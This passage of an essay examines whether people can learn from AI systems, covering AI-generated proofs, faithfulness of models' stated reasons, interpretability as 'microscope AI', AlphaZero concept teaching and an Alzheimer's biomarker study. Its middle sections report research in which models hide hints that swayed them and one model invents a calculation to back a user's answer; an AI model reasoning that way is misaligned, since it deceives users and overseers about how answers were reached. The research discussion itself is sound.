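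The certificate may also belong to a different proof from the one in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the Lean code with the written argument and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. But a student who reads the paper to learn how to solve such problems is studying an argument that the computer hasn't checked.

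A proof gives its reader grounds for belief, but also all the intermediate results and a record of which assumptions each step uses. A mathematician can delete an assumption from the Lean code and see which lines fail. This is close to Woodward's question about what would happen if things were different, but it answers the question only for that proof. Another proof might establish the theorem without the assumption.

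However, much of mathematics can be done without this information. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a later proof can use a theorem but can't depend on how somebody proved it. This is benelliott's view of functions, applied to proofs. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta result already has follow-up work and that four other papers in the release cite it. That shows that the theorem is useful, but not that anyone has learned from the proof, since a mathematician can cite a theorem without reading its proof.

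Many mathematicians want more than that. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group of nine mathematicians, advised OpenAI on the release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) has separate rules for papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands and papers "not yet understood by anybody". For the second kind, the group asks for a Lean version as far as possible, as well as readable introductions, references to where the ideas first appeared, and funding for work to understand the results. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the practical reason for wanting people to understand the papers. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could use those ideas to do many new things, though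 he notes that some people may be happy to leave the understanding to AI models too.

It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the proofs and how much from the writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's reaction to one paper, and a better writer might have made the same argument clear. Even a clear proof can leave its reader wondering why the theorem is true, as the induction for odd numbers does.

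Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a computer could close some of this gap. In his 1980s thesis on programs that understand other programs, he replaced familiar patterns in a program with calls to standard routines. The result did the same thing as the original and was, he hoped, shorter and easier to follow. A proof in Lean is also a kind of program, so he asks whether OpenAI's proofs have equivalent versions that are easier to understand. He judges comprehensibility mainly by length, given a shared library of definitions that readers already know. A good definition shortens a proof wherever the same pattern recurs, and people can reuse it in later proofs.

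This repeats curi's argument about modular programs and adds a way to measure the difference. It also partly supports the opposing view, because a computer could derive the readable proof from the unreadable one, which would mean that the checked proof contained the explanation all along, in a form nobody could use. But length can't be the only test, because the induction for odd numbers takes one line of algebra, while the proof with tiles takes a paragraph or a picture. Letovsky allows that there may be other tests.

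## The view that stated reasons say little about how an answer was reached

Sceptics about stated reasons think that the reasons people and machines give for their advice are often not the ones that led to it. Advice about a chess move or a patient's illness is harder to check than a proof, which a reader can check without knowing how its author found it. People therefore often judge such advice by the reasons that come with it, and they usually assume that those reasons led to the advice.

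AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a tree search with neural networks. The search plays out possible continuations, and the networks estimate how promising the moves and positions are. Anyone can follow the search, because it consists of board positions. But a network's estimate is only a number, such as a 62% chance of winning, and it depends in a complicated way on the huge number of games it was trained on. So AlphaGo could show a student the positions it searched, but not how the networks reached their estimates, which is the most important part of its reasoning.

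A programmer could make AlphaGo give reasons by having it search its continuations for a few that turn out well after the recommended move and print those. A student might find them convincing, but he would learn very little from them about why the network rated the move highly, because the program would have picked them to match the network's estimate. Finding a mistake in one of them would not change that estimate.

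Human experts may be in the same position. A strong Go player sees at a glance that a group of stones is in trouble, and works out a sequence of moves to prove it only when somebody asks. If the sequence turns out to be wrong, he will often keep his opinion, and he may be right to, because it came from thousands of games rather than from that sequence. If he had to play only the moves he could justify best, he would probably play worse. It would be more honest for him to say that he can't explain his feeling, but that he has played at national level for years and such feelings usually turn out to be correct.

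A student can still play the move he prefers against AlphaGo and continue the game until he sees what goes wrong. This shows him why the move is bad, even if he can't tell how the program chose its replies. But answering one question this way may take a whole game, and he has to work out for himself what his losses have in common.

### What people report about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people's explanations of their own behavior can be unreliable. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

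Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using shared theories about what usually makes someone like a thing. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness, so she says that she did too. As evidence, they reported that outside observers who had only heard a description of an experiment tended to guess the same causes as the participants gave. If the participants had been observing their own thinking, they should have done better than the observers.

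The stockings are an extreme case because the four pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to find for their choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people describe their thinking more reliably when they talk while working on a problem and report only what they are attending to at the time. A chess player who mutters that he'll lose his rook if he takes the pawn is probably considering that. His account is less reliable when someone asks him a week later why he declined the pawn.

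### A model that adds one way and explains another

Language models also give reasons for their answers, and researchers can compare those reasons with what happens inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated the network with a more readable one made of units called features, many of which stand for a recognisable idea. They then traced which features activated which others as the model produced an answer, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

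One of their examples is 36 + 59. The model handles this by two routes at once:

1. One route works with approximate sizes. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other route works with last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the total ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

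The second route relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do, but nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying a 1 into the tens column. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one text, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the original feature to add 6 and 9.

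The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but it differs from what they had traced. They traced the model again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but training can adjust the network to do the sums by any method that works, so the explanation need not match the method. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's account, the shoppers based their explanations on shared theories about stockings.

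The researchers acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The explanation also came after the answer, so it was at best a report from memory. A chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer, can affect that answer. In another example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed that it did work from the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

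The same study also found a case where the model worked backward from the user's answer but wrote its steps as if it had worked forward. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do, and then multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but internally it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find the cosine it would need. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one.

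### Hints that models use and don't mention

Tracing is slow, so most researchers test faithfulness using only the model's inputs and outputs. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as somebody's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a learner can't assume that a long explanation is a faithful one. When models were trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints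 more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

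So low rates are not universal, but these figures are less reliable than they look. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, scores the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A program that searched for explicit mentions of the hint found 74.4% faithful. Adding a panel of language models as judges raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a case as faithful only if the hint played a real part in the reasoning, and found 69.7%. For one model, two of the methods differed by more than 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues used another scoring method, so the difference between their 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and the higher rates for newer models is weak evidence that the newer models are more faithful.

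Many models write a long private draft before the answer they show to the user. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But a final answer is much shorter than a draft and omits most of its content, so summarising may explain some of the gap. Either way, a student who sees only the final answer would usually not learn that the hint had mattered.

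Hints are also an artificial test, because they give the model a reason for its answer that has nothing to do with the subject. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. If it says yes to both "Is the first river longer than the second?" and "Is the second longer than the first?", its arguments probably didn't decide both answers. They found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

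### What a model can put into words

These tests show that stated reasons can leave things out, but not whether the model could have stated what was missing. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated how a small change in these numbers would alter the chance of the model producing that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the estimates over a thousand prompts to separate what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one context.

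With these averages, researchers can turn the model's activity at any moment into a short list of words it is ready to use. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

Only a few of these words are strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers suppressed the activity associated with these words, the model still interacted normally, spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar. But it lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions, such as complex reasoning that it does without writing anything down.

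If this is right, stated reasons can be unfaithful in two ways. The model may be unable to report the process it used. The two routes for 36 + 59 may well be an example, although that is a guess. Or the model may have the relevant words available and not use them. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" active inside a model whose text did not make these ideas explicit.

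The finding also makes the sceptical view less plausible for deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added. So the model seems to use some of the same representations for silent reasoning as for speaking. The method for finding these representations is approximate, and its basic version misses any concept that takes more than one of the model's word units to express. It also detects what a model is ready to say, but the model may not say it when a student asks for its reasons.

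### Whether the reasons help anyone predict the model

Another way to judge a stated reason is by whether it helps an observer predict what the system will do next. If a model says it chose a diagnosis because of the patient's age, someone who believes it should expect a different diagnosis for a patient of a different age. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in this way on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions came from real data, and in most pairs the two differed in at most two respects.

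The observers were five other language models. Each saw the first question and the model's answer to it, and then predicted the answer to the second question, once with the model's explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain would be 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. With the better explanations, observers made about a third fewer mistakes.

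This could happen even if the models knew nothing about themselves. Any sensible paragraph about heart disease might help an observer guess what a sensible model would say. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with outside observers. The models' own explanations did better in all five families:

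| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically solid, and even the Gemma models, which write no private draft they could consult, have an advantage. But another model's explanation provides roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so the observers could have learned most of what they did about the subject from any competent model. This is about what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

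The comparison does not support the paper's further conclusion that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The substitute explanations came from models that had given the same answer to one question, not from models that had studied hundreds of the first model's answers. Someone who wanted to predict how a model judges heart patients could ask it about fifty patients who differ only in age. The experiment shows that an explanation adds information to a single answer, but it did not test whether an explanation adds anything to fifty well-chosen answers.

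In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation also led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle doesn't describe how GPT-5.2 chooses, though a student of ethics might still find it worth considering.

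People seem to gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about fourteen more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On a similar task, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. One of these models agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. So the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose observers were all models, may not apply to human readers.

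The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it includes a criterion that also settles the new question. For example, GPT-4 had explained that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper meals only to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly inferred that it wouldn't say most students are guaranteed lunch. Volunteers did badly when a persuasive detail was irrelevant to the new question. One read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

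### Reasons that are false of the system and true of the subject

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is false as a description of the model, but it can still teach someone to add because the method it describes is correct. A pupil who reads it can go on to 47 + 38: 7 and 8 make 15, so he writes 5 and carries the 1, and 4, 3 and 1 make 8, which gives 85. He can check each step, and the method works for numbers of any length. A faithful account would be less useful to him, because he would already need to know that something near 36 plus something near 60 is near 92. He might still learn from it to check his work by estimating the total and looking at the last digit.

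So an unfaithful reason can still be informative, as the chess player's remark about dark squares was, even though the player had traded out of habit. Another AI model might likewise learn something useful from a reasoning trace that misdescribes how the teacher got its answer.

The sceptic can reply that the pupil learned from the people who wrote the arithmetic books, and that Claude only passed on their explanation. This is true, but it hardly matters for a subject that people already understand. It matters more when the system is better than any person. Suppose a Go program recommends a move no professional would consider, and a language model explains it with a familiar proverb about strong shapes. The proverb may be sound advice but have nothing to do with why this move is better than the usual one. The student would then learn only what he could have found in a book, and would miss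 what was new in the program's move.

Faithfulness also affects how much a system's record of success supports its stated reasons. A racing tipster might pick eight winners out of ten and say that he goes by the horses' ears. His record is good evidence that ears matter if he really chooses that way. If he gets his tips from a stable hand, it is still a reason to follow his bets, but not evidence about ears. Likewise, a program's good results support its stated reasons only if those reasons influenced its choices. Otherwise, the learner has to check the reasons independently, which is easy in arithmetic, possible in chess with an engine, and often very hard in medicine.

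Unfaithfulness does the most harm when the answer is wrong and the reasons make it look right. In the cosine example, the model wrote 0.8 because that number led to the user's answer. The true value is about 0.76 for an angle in radians and 0.92 for one in degrees. If the model had only agreed that the answer was 4, the user would have known that it had given no evidence. Instead he got what looked like an independent calculation confirming his own. People given misleading explanations can also be less accurate than people given none.

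It also harms a learner who wants to know how the system reaches its answers. A psychologist studying how networks do arithmetic would learn nothing about that from Claude's explanation that it carried the 1, and a programmer who used the explanation to copy Claude's method of addition would build something different. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic model relies on the patient's age can change the age and see whether the diagnosis changes, but he can't settle the matter by asking the model to explain itself again, because the reply would be another stated reason.

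## The view that knowledge should be read from a system's internals

A doctor who doesn't trust a model's stated reasons can have someone look inside the model instead. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude to trace how it adds 36 and 59, but they wanted to learn about Claude rather than about addition. A more ambitious proposal is to look inside a network to learn about the world.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, calls this microscope AI. Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks at the time, and Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views. A user would train a network to predict data, inspect what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but a microscope would give them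 all the linguistic knowledge it has learned. A linguist might find a word-order rule in it that no grammar book contains, and could then use the rule without asking the program to translate anything.

Olah's motive was safety, because a network that people only inspect can't take dangerous actions. He agreed that networks used as microscopes would probably not compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and he had more hope for other uses of the same tools, such as finding faults in a system before its release. Being commercially uncompetitive is less of a problem for a student, who only needs to learn from the network.

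The proposal works only if an explanation of the system also explains the subject. Olah had argued that it does in an earlier essay, which compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. A person looking through a telescope learns a little about the telescope but much more about the stars. Olah thought that understanding a model had to imply understanding the data it works on. Block's conversation machine is a counterexample, but a real network can't store every case as that machine does. It has to find regularities that cover many cases, and the microscope is meant to reveal them.

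The internals also have to be readable. Olah thought that with enough work people could turn a network into code they could understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. He expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer. Beyond human ability, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

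Studies of chess networks give some support to both expectations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This matches Olah's prediction only loosely, because his prediction was about stronger networks rather than deeper layers. But the deeper layers are closest to the choice of move, so a student who can read only the early ones may mostly find concepts that chess books already teach.

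### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a tree search with a neural network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.

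Each layer of the network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, called a concept vector. The vector is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

If the researchers had started with a human idea, such as a weak king, they could have collected positions with weak kings and looked for weights that picked them out. They couldn't do that for an idea nobody had thought of, so they used the search to tell them what to compare:

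1. They ran the search on a position and kept the line AlphaZero preferred, along with other lines that it had examined and rated clearly worse.
2. They put every position on these lines through the network and recorded the numbers at one layer.
3. They looked for weights that gave each position on the preferred line a higher total than the position at the same depth on a worse line.
4. Of all the weights that did this, they took the set with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs.

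If v is the concept vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the better and worse lines, the problem is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. The problem is convex, which means that a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours.

The L1 norm matters because minimising it tends to set most of the weights to zero. Suppose that a layer had only three numbers, and that the preferred line leads to positions the network represents as (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), while the worse line leads to (2, 3, 2) and (4, 4, 1). The preferred line must score at least 1 higher each time, since otherwise a vector of zeros would do. The second number is higher by 2 on the preferred line both times, while the first and third are each equal once and lower by 1 once. The smallest solution is (0,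 0.5, 0), which uses only the second number. The plan's goal may therefore be whatever that number represents.

The real layers have 16,384 numbers each, so many vectors could separate one good line from one bad one. The researchers therefore added more lines that were worse than the preferred one, including some that leave it after a move or two. Each added line rules out some of the vectors that had fitted by accident. They also reversed the inequality for plans meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece.

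This is why Schut and colleagues needed both AlphaZero's search and its network. The search shows which plan AlphaZero preferred over the alternatives, but only as moves and evaluations. The network's activity may contain something common to the positions in the preferred plan. But their method can find only concepts that the network represents as a direction, and it assumes that one concept explains each plan.

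### Testing whether a concept is useful and new

Most of the vectors this procedure produces are useless to a student. Some represent ideas that every strong player already knows, and others apply only to the position they came from. The researchers filtered them in two ways.

First, they checked whether a concept could help another network. They collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, from a point in training when it chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

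For the concepts reported in detail, a student that made fifty passes through a small set of prototypes did as well on its concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. A student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. This is odd if each set of prototypes teaches one specific idea. The prototypes may be unusually instructive in general, perhaps because they are harder. Random positions are therefore a weak comparison, even for the networks.

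The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set covered. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. At another layer, they covered 6,771 and 6,544. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in the human games, so the difference seems to arise inside the network.

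They then tried to rebuild each concept vector separately from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

They had also looked for concepts only in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever separates them is probably something AlphaZero learned late.

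The filter compares what appears in two collections of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it does not prove that a concept is new to people. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent with little time left on the clock.

### Queen to c1

One prototype shows the kind of idea that passes the filters. White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's king, which stands on f8 with little protection. Most strong players would take the pawn on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which puts the queen on White's back row, further from the black king, and then moves its pieces to the queenside.

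According to AlphaZero, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, but it looks wrong for at least two reasons. It relieves the pressure on a king already in trouble, and it takes so long that Black has time to prepare.

The researchers describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that any such label oversimplifies it. The label wouldn't help a player much, because it doesn't specify when to give up an attack on one side to regroup on the other, and a player who did this in every game would abandon a lot of good attacks. The vector presumably contains some information about when the idea applies, since it fits some positions and not others, but nobody has put that information into words.

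They could say more about an example of another concept. On the ninth move, a grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where it attacks a knight. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. Black has gained a free pawn move, but a few moves later White can give up his queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas the same trade would lose if the pawn had not moved.

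This is an explanation of the subject, and it passes Woodward's test because it covers what would happen if the pawn stood somewhere else. The concept vector led the researchers to the position, but they learned why the bishop move works by studying AlphaZero's search lines. They admit that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with the concept's other examples, such as one in which White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of his own king. They also looked for links between the new vectors and familiar concepts, and found this one linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, as a great many plans are.

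### Teaching four grandmasters

The human study involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received their own set of three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the grandmaster looked for the best move in each position. In the second, he saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, he tried to solve new positions that belonged to the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

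| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 positions (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which doesn't match his scores.) The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

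The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 can't have a standard error below about 0.3. At that minimum, the gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it probably isn't all luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

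The researchers describe no control group for the grandmasters, which is a more serious limitation than the small sample. A player who has just seen twelve positions where the right answer was a strange, quiet move will expect strange, quiet moves in the next twelve. He might reject the natural attack and solve a few more positions without having learned any particular concept. The researchers mention this possibility but reply that top players always look for unobvious ideas and should be harder to influence. That may be so, but these players had missed three-quarters of the answers in the first phase, so a hint about the sort of move to look for could have helped them considerably.

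### What the internals contributed

The researchers found the concepts inside AlphaZero, but they used its internals only to choose which positions to show the grandmasters. The grandmasters saw those positions with recommended moves and search lines, all of which AlphaZero could have provided to anyone who asked about the same positions. They saw no concept vectors, concept labels or explanations of why a move was good, and they didn't know which positions illustrated the same concept.

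This is like a coach teaching the idea of a bad bishop with four well-chosen positions. People who think predictions are all there is to learn can cite the result as support, since the lesson contained only predictions. Those who think knowledge should come from the internals can reply that AlphaZero could analyse an enormous number of positions, and that nobody would have known to put these ones together without the vectors. Both may be right, but the experiment can't show how much the vectors helped, because the researchers never tried teaching the grandmasters without them.

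Finding that out would require a second set of equally hard positions, chosen without using the vectors. These could be positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree and where grandmasters find the right move about a quarter of the time. One group of players would study these positions and another would study the prototypes of a concept, with the same kind of search lines and the same amount of time. Both groups would then take a test on new prototypes. If they improved equally, the players would have learned only that AlphaZero plays strange moves. If the second group improved more, the vectors would have captured something that the prototypes share and that people can learn from examples.

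A study could test the same question on a few grandmasters without a second group. Each player would be tested on four concepts before and after studying only two of them. General alertness should improve results on all four concepts, while knowledge of a concept should help mainly with the two studied. But telling a 25% success rate from a 47% one with reasonable confidence takes around seventy test positions in each condition, more than the whole study had in its final phase. That is a lot to ask of world champions, so weaker players might be better subjects, if they can learn these concepts at all.

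A third group could receive the prototypes in labelled sets, or with an attempted description of the concept. This would show whether knowing which examples belong together adds anything to seeing them. The researchers suggest another improvement, letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero. Players could then see why it had rejected Rxh5, which they can't learn from the line beginning with Qc1.

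### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Scientists need to study a network's internals more than chess players do, because they often can't check an idea with an engine. One of the most promising attempts so far comes from two companies, Prima Mente and Goodfire. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network trained on human DNA and on methyl groups, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. With an added classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the company, which specialises in studying the internals of networks, tried to find out what the detection relied on.

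The researchers first checked what they could read from the network's last layer. They could read a fragment's methyl groups and length accurately, and its origin less accurately. This showed only what information was available, so to find out what the classifier used, they trained a second network to break the layer's activity down into separate features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

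The researchers had expected methyl groups to matter most because earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on them. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

The researchers then built a new classifier that scores blood samples without using Pleiades, which makes this a real example of microscope AI. They calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept the eleven that were most consistently useful and combined them into a score with a simple statistical formula.

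They developed the formula on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Their measure of success was the chance that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person, which would be 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one:

| What the classifier used | Result on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
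| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The fragment-length score did better than chance, but with so few people the intervals are very wide, and the test could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent. Its interval overlaps the other two, so its advantage over them could be partly luck. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't just detect brain damage of any kind.

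Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences obtained by reverse-engineering a model of this kind, but the limitations the company lists support a more modest description. The analysis shows what drives the network's diagnosis, but fragment length might track either the disease or something about how the samples were collected. For example, if the patients' blood had waited longer in the laboratory than everyone else's, a network might pick up the effects of the delay, and the explanation would be correct about the network but wrong about Alzheimer's.

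The result on people from a separate study makes such an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire said tests on larger groups were under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time. The effect is a promising hypothesis about Alzheimer's, but it won't count as knowledge until other researchers confirm it.

It is also unclear how much the internals were needed. Someone with access only to Pleiades's diagnoses might have shortened the fragments in a sample and seen the diagnosis change, and someone without Pleiades could have calculated the same measures from the same blood. But both would have had to think of fragment length first, and the researchers say they had expected something else. They describe their method as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first. As in the chess study, looking inside the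 system mainly helped people decide what to examine, and they could then check their findings by other means.

### When several explanations fit one network

So far, a system's internals have seemed to show definitively what it does. In Flanagan's example, the programmer could reveal the detour through 2n − n by showing his program. A trained network has no programmer who knows its procedure, so researchers have to work it out from the numbers.

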